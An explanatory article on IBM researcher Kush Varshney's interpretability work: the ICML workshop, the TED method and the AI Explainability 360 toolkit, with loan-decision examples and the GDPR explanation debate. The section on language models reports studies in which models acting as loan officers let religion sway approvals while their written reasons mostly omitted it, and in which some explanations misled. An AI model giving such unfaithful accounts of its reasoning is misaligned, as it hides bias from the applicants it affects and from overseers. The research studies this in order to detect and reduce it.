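# Kush Varshney on Interpretability: AI Explainability 360, TED and the ICML Workshop

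## Interpretability and the ICML workshop Varshney co-organised

Interpretability research in machine learning is the study of how people can understand why a model produced a particular output, or how the model behaves in general. Kush R. Varshney, a researcher at IBM, has published on the subject since at least 2013, nearly always with co-authors. From 2016 to 2020 he helped run a workshop on it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. He also co-authored TED, a training method, and AI Explainability 360, a toolkit.

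### One refused loan

Suppose a bank wants a model to judge loan applications. For each past applicant, it has *features*, written X, such as income, total debt and number of late payments. It also has a *label*, written Y, which is the answer the model should learn to give. In this case, the label is whether the person repaid. Training searches for a function from X to Y that makes few mistakes, but the function doesn't have to give reasons for its predictions. The bank may end up with a model that averages five hundred decision trees and predicts repayment very well. When an applicant asks why the bank refused her, the loan officer can tell her only that her score was too low.

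A *local* explanation would cover only her refusal, for instance that her debts were too high for her income. A *global* explanation would describe the whole model, for instance that late payments matter most. The bank has a few ways to get one or the other. It can train a *directly interpretable* model, which is simple enough for people to read, such as a list of five rules. It can keep the five hundred trees and run a separate method on them afterwards, which gives a *post-hoc* explanation. Or it can train a *self-explaining* model, which outputs a reason with each prediction, whether or not anyone can understand its workings. TED produces models of this last kind.

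An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the output. The five rules are faithful because they are the model. A post-hoc method doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. It might attribute the decision to the applicant's debts when the trees had used her postcode, and she could spend two years paying off debts that hadn't affected the decision.

### Varshney's case for interpretable models

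Varshney first argued for readable models on grounds of safety. Standard training picks the model with the lowest average error on past cases and assumes that future cases will be similar. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) pointed out that past data can contain quirks that will not hold later, and that highly complex models pick them up because doing so raises their accuracy. He borrowed his remedy from inherently safe design, in which engineers remove a hazard instead of trying to control it, for example by building an airship that doesn't use hydrogen. If people can read a model, they can find the quirks and remove them. He conceded that this may reduce accuracy when future cases do resemble past ones, but thought the trade-off worthwhile in applications like loan approval, medical diagnosis and sentencing.

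*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of a model, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The pattern was real because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model for triage would have given them less care, and the pattern would have disappeared. A doctor who could read "asthma lowers risk" in the model would remove it. But the argument depends on readers noticing such problems, and Varshney offered no experiment on how often they do.

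Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) wrote in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that post-hoc explanations do not count as inherently safe design because "the interpretation is not the decision rule that is actually ...". Repairing the explanation therefore does not necessarily repair the model.

Varshney was meanwhile working on ways to train readable models. Su, Wei, Varshney and Malioutov (2016), in *Interpretable Two-Level Boolean Rule Learning for Classification*, learned rules made of clauses: AND joins the conditions within a clause, and OR joins the clauses. Their program minimises

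(size of the errors) + θ × (number of features in the rule)

where the size of an error is the number of features one would have to add or remove to get that case right, and θ sets the price of length. One of the rules it learned diagnoses Parkinson's disease from voice recordings with five conditions.

The accuracy lost by keeping rules short varied a lot between data sets. On a set of telescope data, one version of the method used about 11 features and got 17.4% of cases wrong, while C5.0, an established decision-tree program, got 14.1% wrong but used 367 features. On the Parkinson's data, the short rules had a lower error rate than C5.0 (12.8% against 16.4%) and used about half as many features. RIPPER, a rule learner from 1995, did better still there, with 10.7% error and six features, and the four researchers acknowledged that it looked slightly stronger on the eight smaller of their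 ten data sets. On two data sets, their program produced a rule with no features, which gives every case the same answer. They measured interpretability only by the length of the rules and did not ask anyone to read them.

Two years later Varshney made a mathematical argument. Varshney, Khanduri and colleagues (2018), in *Why Interpretability in Machine Learning?*, answered the claim that only a model's accuracy matters. In high-stakes settings a person makes the final decision, so the accuracy that counts is that of the person and the model together. In their setup the model observes features x₁ and computes the likelihood ratio

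Λ(x₁) = f(x₁ | Y = 1) / f(x₁ | Y = 0)

which measures how strongly the features favour one answer over the other. It then sends the person one of *k* messages, depending on the band into which the ratio falls. The person combines the message with evidence of their own. Two messages (*k* = 2) stand for a black box that gives a bare yes or no, and more than two stand for an interpretable model. They proved that a larger *k* gives larger Chernoff information, a quantity that sets how fast the best achievable error rate can shrink as evidence accumulates.

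An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose an applicant is equally likely to repay or default, and the loan officer knows the applicant has a signed job offer, which is three times as common among people who repay as among those who default. If the model's only negative output is "refuse", which implies odds of repayment of 1 to 4, the job offer raises the odds to 3 to 4 and the officer refuses. If the model can separate "borderline" (1 to 2) from "clearly refuse" (1 to 10), the job offer raises a borderline applicant's odds to 3 to 2 and the officer approves.

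The theorem supports less than the paper's title suggests. It assumes a person who combines evidence perfectly and so never does worse with more detailed information. Varshney and colleagues acknowledged that their setup does not distinguish an interpretable model from a black box that reports its confidence in several bands. They therefore proved the value of more detailed messages, which need not contain reasons. They also assumed unlimited data, under which interpretable and uninterpretable models are equally accurate, and this removes the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that Varshney had conceded in 2016.

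### The workshop, 2016 to 2020

Varshney, his IBM colleague Dmitry Malioutov and Been Kim, then at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, organised the first Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning, in New York on 23 June 2016. In ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016), they said the workshop aimed to bring together researchers who study interpretable machine learning, and they included post-hoc methods for black boxes among the topics. The *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016) list five invited speakers: Susan Athey, Caruana, Jacob Feldman, Percy Liang and Hanna Wallach. Su and co-authors cited Feldman's research on how people learn concepts to support treating short rules as interpretable.

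The organisers thus invited work on post-hoc explanation in the same year that Varshney and Alemzadeh judged it insufficient for safe design. The papers a workshop accepts are poor evidence of what its organisers believe. Better evidence comes from their own papers (the Boolean rules paper and the 2018 theorem were both workshop papers) and from their call for the second meeting, held in Sydney on 10 August 2017. In that call, ICML's *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)*, they wrote that the black-box nature of deep networks "offers little comfort to decision makers" such as doctors and judges, and they called it imperative to develop interpretable models with excellent accuracy. Adrian Weller had by then joined the three founders. P. W. Koh and D. Sontag gave invited talks, and Weller moderated a panel of Kim, Varshney, Tony Jebara and Bernhard Schölkopf.

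The third meeting, in Stockholm on 14 July 2018, was larger. Kim, Varshney and Weller (2018), in *Proceedings of the 2018 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*, collected seventeen papers, up from nine in Kim, Malioutov and colleagues (2017), *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*. A few of the 2018 papers, including a study of how robust existing explanation methods are and a benchmark for comparing them, tested those methods instead of proposing new ones. Cynthia Rudin, Barbara Engelhardt, and Fernanda Viégas with Martin Wattenberg gave the invited talks listed in the workshop's programme, ICML's *Location and Registration*.

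According to ICML's *Human In the Loop Learning (HILL)* (2019), the organisers of the workshop's fourth edition joined those of a workshop on interactive data analysis to hold a single event under a different name on 14 June 2019. For interpretability, the programme included an hour of contributed talks and a discussion with Solon Barocas and Peter Eckersley of Senate Bill 10, a Californian law on pretrial release. The online meeting of 17 July 2020 was therefore the fifth. ICML lists its seven organisers: Varshney, Kim, Weller, Umang Bhatt, Amit Dhurandhar, Dennis Wei and Alice Xiang. They kept the earlier aims and added links to machine reasoning and planning. The keynote speakers included the computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez, the statistician Donald Rubin and the lawyer Mason Kortz.

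### Lipton on what the word means

Lipton's paper, from the New York meeting, complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. Lipton found that they meant several different things. Some meant transparency, which could be that a person can work through the whole model in a reasonable time (Lipton calls this simulatability), that each input and parameter has a plain meaning (decomposability), or that researchers understand the training procedure well enough to know it will reach a unique solution. Others meant post-hoc explanation, meaning a sentence, a picture or a list of similar cases supplied after the fact.

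A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Mathematicians understand the training of linear models thoroughly, but nobody can simulate one with thousands of engineered features, so Lipton rejected the common claim that linear models are simply more interpretable than deep networks. The distinction also makes Varshney's argument more precise. To catch a bad feature, a reader needs a small model and needs to know what each part of it means. C5.0's output consists of rules, but with 367 features it would fail the simulatability test.

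Two of Lipton's warnings bear on what Varshney did next. The first is that people who tune explanations to satisfy an audience may get plausible but misleading ones. If a system learns to imitate human explanations, its explanations may not match how it makes decisions, and TED also learns its reasons from examples that people supply. The second is that insisting on transparency could block models that would improve health care. Lipton and Varshney weigh this trade-off between transparency and accuracy differently, and much depends on how far future cases will differ from past ones. If they differ little, patients lose a real benefit when a hospital gives up accuracy for a readable model, but the loss is smaller if they differ a lot, because some of the accuracy measured on past cases would not carry over to new ones.

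### The dispute over a "right to explanation"

Goodman and Flaxman (2016) gave the New York workshop a legal reason to care about interpretability in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*. The European Parliament had just adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was due to take effect in 2018 and allowed fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of global revenue, whichever is greater. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Articles 13 and 14 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Goodman and Flaxman concluded that the law would "effectively create" a right to ask for an explanation of a decision about oneself. They thought an adequate explanation would at least relate features to predictions, so that people could ask whether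 the model is less likely to recommend a loan to a minority applicant.

They also simulated a lender, using synthetic data in which everyone had a 95% chance of repaying, regardless of race. The lender approved only applicants for whom the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was above 90%. Whenever non-white people made up less than 30% of the population, it refused every non-white applicant, not because of anything in their finances but because it had seen too few non-white people to be confident in their chance of repaying.

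Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disputed the legal reading in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished explanations of how a system functions from explanations of a specific decision. The GDPR mentions "an explanation of the decision reached" only in Recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble. An earlier draft had contained such a right, and legislators seem to have left it out on purpose. They argued that the GDPR gives people only a "right to be informed". A credit-scoring company would have to tell an applicant what kinds of data it uses and what the score is for, but not how it weighed her own record, so she would get something close to a global explanation but no local one. Even if Recital 71 were binding, it would cover only fully automated decisions, so it would not apply to a bank where an officer actually makes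 the decision.

In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, Selbst and Powles (2017) agreed that no single provision is called a "right to explanation", but argued that the right exists, based on the "meaningful information" that Articles 13 to 15 require. Wachter and colleagues are right about where the explicit wording appears, but "meaningful" is vague enough that a court could ask for more than a general description of the system.

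### Interpretable to whom?

None of this settles who the explanation is for. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, a Stockholm paper from IBM and Cardiff University, argued that nobody should call a system interpretable without naming the person who has to interpret it. They described six roles, which for a loan look like this:

| Role | In the loan case | What they want to know |
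|---|---|---|
| Creator | The lender or its software supplier | How to improve the system |
| Operator | Customer-facing staff | Whether they are giving the system the right inputs |
| Executor | Senior staff who set the lending policy | Whether the decisions are good ones |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | Why she was refused, and what she could change |
| Data-subject | Earlier borrowers | How the system uses their data |
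| Examiner | A regulator or ombudsman | Whether the system complies with the rules |

These interests can conflict. The applicant wants to know how to lower her risk score, but the lender fears that applicants who know how will game it. Not everyone needs an explanation of an output. Earlier borrowers never see an output, so they benefit from openness about the training data instead. AI Explainability 360 addresses these different needs with a decision tree for choosing explanations. It calls the people who receive explanations *consumers*, and a type of consumer, such as loan officer or applicant, a *persona*.

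Tomsett and colleagues arrived at the roles by talking through scenarios, and they disagreed about whether the doctor or the patient is the executor of a medical decision. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises role-based schemes in general as too coarse and too static. Such schemes tend to assume that only people who build models need fine detail, but an auditor with little machine learning expertise might want it too.

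## TED: training a model to give a reason with each decision

*TED* (Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2019) introduced Teaching Explanations for Decisions, a method that Varshney developed with seven IBM colleagues. Experts attach a reason to every case in the training data, and the model learns to predict the reason as well as the decision. The paper compares this to training a new loan officer. A supervisor goes through old applications with her, shows her which to approve and which to refuse, and gives a reason each time, such as "insufficient salary". Before long the officer decides new applications alone and gives the reasons she learned.

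Hind and colleagues set three requirements for an explanation. It should justify the decision in a way that increases trust, often by including something the consumer can check (*justification*). It should be no more complex than the consumer can handle, so an equation may suit a statistician but not a borrower (*complexity match*). And it should use the terms of the consumer's field (*domain match*). None of the three requires the explanation to be faithful. They divided consumers into four groups, much as Tomsett and colleagues had described six roles, and concluded that a system needs information about the consumer to give a meaningful explanation. In TED, that information comes from the people who write the reasons.

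### How the algorithm works

To the features X and the label Y of each training case, TED adds a reason, E. A reason can be a sentence, a number or a picture, and it doesn't have to mention any feature. A loan officer could write that the information in an application is not trustworthy. The simplest version of the method has four steps:

1. Give each distinct reason an identifier.
2. Fuse the label and the reason of each case into one new class, YE.
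3. Train any ordinary classifier to predict YE from X.
4. For a new case, split the predicted YE back into Y and E, and show both.

Hind and colleagues illustrated this with eight cancer patients, three treatments and five reasons:

| Patients | Treatment (Y) | Reason (E) | Fused class (YE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | A | 1 | A1 |
| 3, 4 | A | 2 | A2 |
| 5, 6 | B | 3 | B3 |
| 7 | B | 4 | B4 |
| 8 | C | 5 | C5 |

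TED gives the classifier five classes to learn, instead of the three it would have without the reasons. If it puts a ninth patient in class A2, the doctor sees "treatment A" and reason 2. The classifier can choose only among classes in the training data, so it can't recommend treatment C for a reason that experts gave only for treatment A. But fusing treatments with reasons spreads the same patients over more classes, and here B4 and C5 have one example each.

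Hind and colleagues listed several practical advantages of TED. A company can keep its existing learning algorithm and doesn't have to reveal how it works. The full list of reasons exists before anyone uses the model, so an auditor can ask a bank for every reason it would ever give for refusing a loan. They also suggested that having to write reasons might expose biased decisions, because these are harder to justify. They did not test this, and a biased officer may easily find a reason that sounds acceptable. They wrote that the explanations are guaranteed to match the domain's complexity, since a domain expert writes them. That works when the expert and the consumer have similar knowledge, but a loan officer's wording may still confuse an applicant. They suggested that future systems could keep several versions of each reason for different readers.

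### Two tests on reasons made by rules

TED needs training data that includes reasons. Such data sets were not readily available, so Hind and colleagues used rules to generate the reasons. Their first test used the 4,520 legal, unfinished positions in tic-tac-toe. A program labelled each position with a preferred move and one of four reasons, tried in this order: the move wins, it blocks the opponent's win, it threatens a win, or it takes an empty square. They trained a small neural network on 90% of the positions and tested it on the rest.

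Trained on moves alone, the network chose the preferred move in 96.5% of the 452 test positions. Adding reasons to the training data raised this to 97.4%, or about four more positions. The network got both the move and the reason right in 96.3%, so in about five positions it chose the preferred move but gave the wrong reason.

The second test used the HELOC dataset, the roughly 10,000 home equity credit applications that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a contest in 2018. The label records whether the borrower fell 90 days or more behind on payments within two years. For the reasons, Hind and colleagues took two rules that IBM researchers had entered in the contest. An applicant counts as a good risk if she satisfies either one:

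- satisfactory accounts ≥ 23 AND external risk estimate ≥ 70 AND revolving debt ≤ 63% of the limit
- satisfactory accounts ≤ 22 AND external risk estimate ≥ 76 AND revolving debt ≤ 78% of the limit

The number of satisfactory accounts determines which rule applies to her. Each rule has four possible reasons, one for satisfying it and three for failing it (the risk estimate is too low, the debt is too high, or both), which makes eight in total. Someone with 25 satisfactory accounts, a risk estimate of 68 and debt at 50% of her limit falls under the first rule and fails it only because her risk estimate is too low.

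A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicted the label correctly 99.2% of the time without reasons and 99.6% with them. It predicted the reason correctly 99.4% of the time. These figures are weak evidence about lending, because the two rules matched what borrowers actually did only 72% of the time. Hind and colleagues changed every label that disagreed with the rules, since their method needed labels and reasons to be consistent. A model that reproduced the rules perfectly would be wrong about more than a quarter of real borrowers. Hind and colleagues acknowledged that the accuracies "may be artificially high" and concluded only that a model can learn people's reasons very accurately to the extent that those reasons follow simple logic.

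They had also asked how useful the explanations were, but measured this by how often the predicted reason matched the one the rules had assigned. No loan officer or applicant read the explanations. Some of the reasons would also have done badly on domain match. For example, the external risk estimate resembles a credit score, so an applicant who fails on it learns little more than that her score was too low. In a follow-up without Varshney, *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020) removed that feature because it made the explanations more opaque.

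### Tests on data made by people

The same eight researchers also tried TED on human judgements. *Teaching Meaningful Explanations* (Codella, Hind and colleagues, 2018) used photographs, odours and skin lesions. *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* (Codella, Hind and colleagues, 2019) presented the odour and skin results at the joint event that replaced the fourth interpretability workshop. In the photograph and odour data, the "reason" is a set of numerical ratings, which can't easily be combined with a label into a manageable number of classes, so the researchers used two other versions of TED.

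The *multi-task* version trains a network with two outputs, one for the label and one for the reason. The outputs share the network's earlier layers, and training minimises

(error on Y) + λ × (error on E)

where λ sets how much the reasons count. In the *nearest-neighbour* version, a network turns each case into a list of numbers called an embedding. For a new case, the program finds the *k* training cases with the closest embeddings and averages their labels and reasons, giving closer cases more weight. To make closeness meaningful, the researchers trained the embeddings on pairs of cases. A pair with similar labels or reasons incurs a penalty of 1 − cos(f₁, f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the two embeddings and the cosine is 1 when they point the same way. A dissimilar pair incurs a penalty only if its cosine exceeds a set margin. Training thus pulls similar cases together and pushes the others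 apart.

The table gives the best label accuracy they reported for each data set. The middle column covers nearest-neighbour methods that used labels but no reasons.

| Data (test cases) | Baseline | Nearest neighbours, labels only | Nearest neighbours, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (1,000) | 41.4% | 51.1% | 52.6% |
| Skin lesions (600) | 70.5% | 71.8% | 73.3% |
| Odours (69) | 52.2% | 60.9% | 65.2% |

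Every figure in the last column is better than its baseline, but for photographs and odours most of the gain came from switching to nearest neighbours rather than from using reasons. For skin lesions, the switch accounted for about half the gain. Each nearest-neighbour figure is also the best of several settings, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

Reasons were much harder to predict for the skin lesions than for rule-made data. The label was one of three diagnoses, and the reason was one of 47 groups into which a non-expert had sorted the images by appearance, so it amounted to "this lesion looks like those ones". The multi-task run that was best at predicting reasons named the right group for 44.7% of images, compared with 41.1% for a baseline network. But its diagnoses were right for only 65.4% of images, compared with 70.5% for a network trained on diagnoses alone.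 The run with the best diagnoses (73.3%) named the right group for only 33.7%. Only one of the nine values of λ tested beat both baselines, with 71.5% for diagnoses and 43.2% for groups.

The odour data should have suited TED well, because even an expert would struggle to turn its chemical features into an explanation. Each of the 476 molecules had about 5,000 of these features, such as the angles between bonds. The label was how pleasant the molecule smelled, and the reasons were 19 other ratings, such as "musky" and "burnt", averaged over 49 people. When the researchers sorted pleasantness into three bands, TED's best run put 45 of the 69 test molecules in the right band, against 36 for a random forest. In the same run, though, the average error on the original 100-point scale rose from 8.9 to 10.5 points. A gain of nine molecules is not much evidence that TED improves accuracy, and the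 two measures disagree.

People supplied the lesion groups and smell ratings, but not as reasons for a decision. The companion papers therefore tested whether a model can predict two kinds of human judgement at once. TED requires that ability, but the tests did not show whether a model can learn the reasons that a doctor or loan officer would give.

### Who writes the reasons

Collecting real reasons takes experts' time. In response, Codella and colleagues cited earlier studies in which experts often took no longer to give a label and a reason than to give the label alone. Those studies used text, where an annotator can mark the words that determined the label, and it isn't clear that giving reasons for decisions about loan files or scans would be as quick. Codella and colleagues added that the nearest-neighbour version might need no extra work, because users who search for similar cases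 show which ones they find similar by how they use the results.

In the 2020 follow-up, Hind and colleagues called the need for training reasons a "significant drawback" and found a way to reduce it. They trained one model on the cases that had reasons, used it to fill in reasons for the rest, and then ran TED as usual. With reasons on only 10% of cases, accuracy fell only slightly for three of the four classifiers they tried. They used HELOC and a synthetic employee-retention set, again with reasons generated by rules. Such reasons may take few examples to learn, and they left reasons written by people to future work. Their results also qualify the claim that TED works with any classifier. With more than 30 possible reasons, random forests stayed close to 100% accurate, but LightGBM, a popular tree-based method, sometimes predicted labels 40% less accurately than without reasons.

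Cheaper labelling doesn't help when the labels don't come from a person's decisions. If a bank trains a model on whether borrowers repaid, its labels record events, and Hind and colleagues noted that it is not trivial to look at an old application and explain why that borrower later defaulted. They considered TED best suited to cases where someone produces the label and the reason together. The bank could instead train on its loan officers' past decisions, which would give it consistent reasons, but the model would repeat the officers' mistakes.

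### The reason given and the reason used

Codella and colleagues describe TED's task as estimating

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) × p(e | y, x)

The first factor is the probability of label *y* for a case with features *x*, which ordinary training also estimates. The second is the probability that experts would give reason *e* for that label, regardless of how the model reached its prediction. The main objection to TED is based on this second factor. The model predicts what a person would say, which may not reflect how it reached its prediction. Lipton's warning about imitated explanations anticipated this objection.

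Suppose a bank's officers refuse many applicants from one postcode and write "insufficient income" each time. If postcode predicts those refusals better than income does, the classifier will learn to use postcode to predict "refuse, insufficient income". An applicant refused this way receives the reason an officer would have written, and TED's accuracy measure counts it as correct, although a higher income might not have helped her.

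Hind and colleagues wrote that TED does not try to probe the model's reasoning and "seeks to replicate the reasoning process of a human domain user". They considered methods that look inside a model better suited to the people who build it. They also cited research showing that people prefer simple and coherent explanations, even over more likely ones. This is a fair answer for a doctor who wants to know how a colleague would justify a treatment, but a poor one for the applicant above. The phrase "replicate the reasoning process" also overstates what TED does, because the training data contain the experts' decisions and stated reasons but not the thinking that connected them.

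American lenders may not be allowed to settle for this. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), in its official interpretation of the rules on credit refusals, requires that the stated reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reads the rules and the purposes of the law behind them as requiring faithful explanations.

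They also showed that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One measure keeps only the facts that the explanation names and checks whether the model's prediction stays the same. Another removes those facts and checks whether the prediction changes. If an applicant's debts and her late payments would each have been enough for a refusal, an explanation that names only her debts scores well on the first measure and badly on the second. TED adds another difficulty, because a reason like "not trustworthy" may not correspond to any particular feature that one could keep or remove.

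None of the TED papers reported a test of this kind. The HELOC data would probably not have exposed a problem, because the same two rules produced the labels and the reasons. A model that learned both almost perfectly would usually change its decision when the condition named in the reason changed. The danger arises when people's stated reasons differ from their real ones, which could not happen in the data Hind and colleagues had built.

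### Evidence from language models

Researchers have run such tests on large language models, which also learned from human examples how to justify an answer. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models act as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. They changed one detail at a time and checked whether the model's written reasoning cited it. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when an added sentence gave them a minority religion. When the decision flipped, it cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it refused one, writing that the applicant's debts were too high for his income, and approved the other, writing that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. The effect on approvals was small, but a reader could not have detected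 it from either explanation.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, came to a more favourable view by asking whether explanations help someone predict what a model will do next. They gave 18 models decisions based on tables of data, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted each model's answer for a similar case, with and without its explanation. The score is

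(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

so 100% means that the explanation removed every error and 0% that it removed none. The models scored between 11% and 37%. However, between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong.

In one comparison, they replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The score fell only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, so roughly nine-tenths of the benefit came from explanations written without information about the model's workings. An expert's reason could likewise help an applicant predict a TED model's decisions without being faithful to how the model works, but Hind and colleagues did not measure whether it does.

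A language model writes its reasons freely, and its answer may depend on reasoning it has already written, whereas TED selects a decision and a reason together from a fixed list. That makes TED easier to audit, but it also prevents a TED model from giving a reason that the experts left out. If no loan officer ever wrote "religion" as a reason, the model would never give it as one, even for decisions that religion affected.

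Pushing a model towards human-like reasons does not necessarily help either. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to make a small edit to a text that would flip their own answer. When told to identify the key evidence first, the models more often edited passages that human annotators had marked as important, but the edits flipped the answer less often.

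In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained models directly for faithfulness. They inserted a word or phrase into a question, checked whether the model's answer changed, and rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion only if the answer had changed. In two small models, the correlation between what changed the answer and what the explanation mentioned rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, although the skill transferred weakly to other kinds of insertion. They could not prepare the correct explanations in advance, because whether a word matters depends on the model and can change during training. TED's reasons are fixed before training, so a model can learn from them which reasons experts give, but not which features it will come to rely on.

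## AI Explainability 360: matching the explanation to the person

IBM released AI Explainability 360 (AIX360) in August 2019 with eight explanation methods, including TED, and two metrics for scoring explanations. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2020) describes the toolkit and includes a decision tree for choosing a method.

### Four groups of consumers

Hind and colleagues had already sorted consumers into four groups in the TED paper. The sample questions below come from *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, a set of slides by Luss (2019), a co-author of the toolkit.

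| Group | Examples | Sample question | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision makers | Loan officers, doctors, judges | "Why did you recommend this treatment?" | Grounds for trusting a recommendation, and perhaps insight for later decisions |
| People affected | Loan applicants, patients | "Why was my loan denied? How can I be approved?" | To know whether the system treated them fairly and what they could change |
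| Regulators | Government agencies | "Prove that your system didn't discriminate." | Evidence that decisions are safe and fair |
| System builders | Data scientists, developers | "Is the system performing well?" | To know whether the system works as expected and how to improve it |

Hind and colleagues expected builders to want the most complex explanations. They thought decision makers would need the terms of their own field but have less patience for complexity, and people affected by the decisions would need simple reasons without formulas or industry terms. A regulator might be satisfied with evidence that the whole process, including the training data, is fair. These guesses are plausible, but Hind and colleagues offered no interviews or surveys to support them.

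### The decision tree

The user of the tree first chooses between a static explanation, which stays the same whatever the person makes of it, and an interactive one, which lets the person ask for more detail or a different kind of explanation. The next choice is between explaining a data set and explaining a model. For a model, the user then chooses between local and global explanations, and between a post-hoc method and a model that needs none. The tree has ten endpoints:

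| Path | What the person gets | Method in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive | An explanation they can question | None |
| Static, data, samples | Typical cases from a data set | ProtoDash |
| Static, data, distributions | How values are spread across a data set | None |
| Static, data, features | Meaningful features learned from images | DIP-VAE |
| Static, model, local, self-explaining | A decision with a reason | TED |
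| Static, model, local, post-hoc, samples | Similar past cases | ProtoDash |
| Static, model, local, post-hoc, features | The features behind one prediction | CEM, or CEM-MAF for complex images |
| Static, model, global, directly interpretable | A model people can read | BRCG or GLRM |
| Static, model, global, post-hoc, surrogate | A simpler stand-in for the model | ProfWeight |
| Static, model, global, post-hoc, visualisation | Pictures of how the model behaves | None |

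Arya and colleagues invited outside contributors to fill the three empty branches. Researchers elsewhere had already developed many ways to visualise models, such as plots of how predictions change with one feature, but had done much less work on interactive explanations and on explaining data through distributions.

To show how the tree works, Arya and colleagues imagined a bank whose approval process combines statistical models with business rules. The bank wants to keep this process, and three people want explanations of it.

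### Similar customers for the loan officer

A loan officer wants to check the model's recommendation to approve an applicant called Alice. The officer needs a static, local, post-hoc explanation based on samples, which ProtoDash provides. If earlier officers had written down reasons for their decisions, this officer could use TED instead.

Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, set out to represent a data set by a few weighted examples, called prototypes. The same procedure can represent a single applicant by a few past customers. It looks for non-negative weights *w* that maximise

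wᵀμ − ½ wᵀKw

where μ records how similar each past customer is to Alice, and K how similar the past customers are to one another. The first term rewards resemblance to Alice, and the second penalises prototypes that duplicate each other. ProtoDash adds one customer at a time, choosing the one with the highest value of μ − Kw, and then recalculates all the weights.

Suppose three past customers have similarities to Alice of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.5, on a scale where identical people score 1. ProtoDash picks the first and gives him a weight of 0.8. The second customer's similarity to the first is 0.95, so her remaining value is 0.75 − 0.95 × 0.8 = −0.01. The third's similarity to the first is only 0.2, so his is 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.34. ProtoDash therefore picks the third customer, although the second is more like Alice. It then recalculates the weights as 0.73 and 0.35, which are not the customers'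 similarities to Alice. The officer gets a more varied set of comparisons than a nearest-neighbour search would give her.

The toolkit's web demo seems to confuse the two. It uses the HELOC data, and Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2022), in *AI Explainability 360*, reproduced its table for an applicant called Robert. These are some of the rows:

| | Robert | James | Danielle | Franklin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
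| Outcome | – | Defaulted | Defaulted | Defaulted |
| Similarity to Robert (0 to 1) | – | 0.690 | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| External risk estimate | 78 | 71 | 72 | 69 |
| Satisfactory accounts | 33 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
| Revolving debt, % of limit | 21 | 17 | 16 | 85 |

ProtoDash returns weights, which the toolkit's credit example scales to add up to 1, and the "similarity" figures are probably these scaled weights. If so, Danielle's 0.114 may be low because James already accounts for most of what she and Robert have in common, so it doesn't mean that she is very unlike Robert.

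The three defaults may also be weaker evidence than they look. In the toolkit paper, the officer looks for similar people who had the same result as the applicant. Such a search would return three defaulters even if most customers like Robert had repaid. Under the two contest rules that Hind and colleagues used to test TED, Robert would be a good risk, and so would James and Danielle, because all three have at least 23 satisfactory accounts, a risk estimate of at least 70 and debt below 63% of their limit. Those rules are often wrong, as they were for James and Danielle, but an officer who saw the rules instead of the table would have a reason to approve Robert.

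### A changed profile for the applicant

The bank has refused another applicant, Bob, who wants to know why and what he could do about it. His path ends at local, post-hoc explanations based on features, for which the toolkit offered the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM).

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, took the idea behind CEM from medicine and criminology. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, but the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. The symptoms present are *pertinent positives* and the missing ones are *pertinent negatives*. For a neural network's prediction, CEM finds a minimal set of features that would produce the same prediction by themselves, the pertinent positives, and a minimal set whose addition would change it, the pertinent negatives. In one example, a network recognises a handwritten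 3, and adding a short horizontal line at the top would have changed the prediction to 5.

Bob needs the pertinent negatives. CEM looks for an addition δ to his profile that minimises

c × (the model's remaining preference for refusal) + β × Σ|δ| + Σδ² + γ × (how unrealistic the new profile is)

The second term keeps the number of changed features low, and the third discourages large changes. The optional last term uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce ordinary cases, which makes larger errors on unusual ones.

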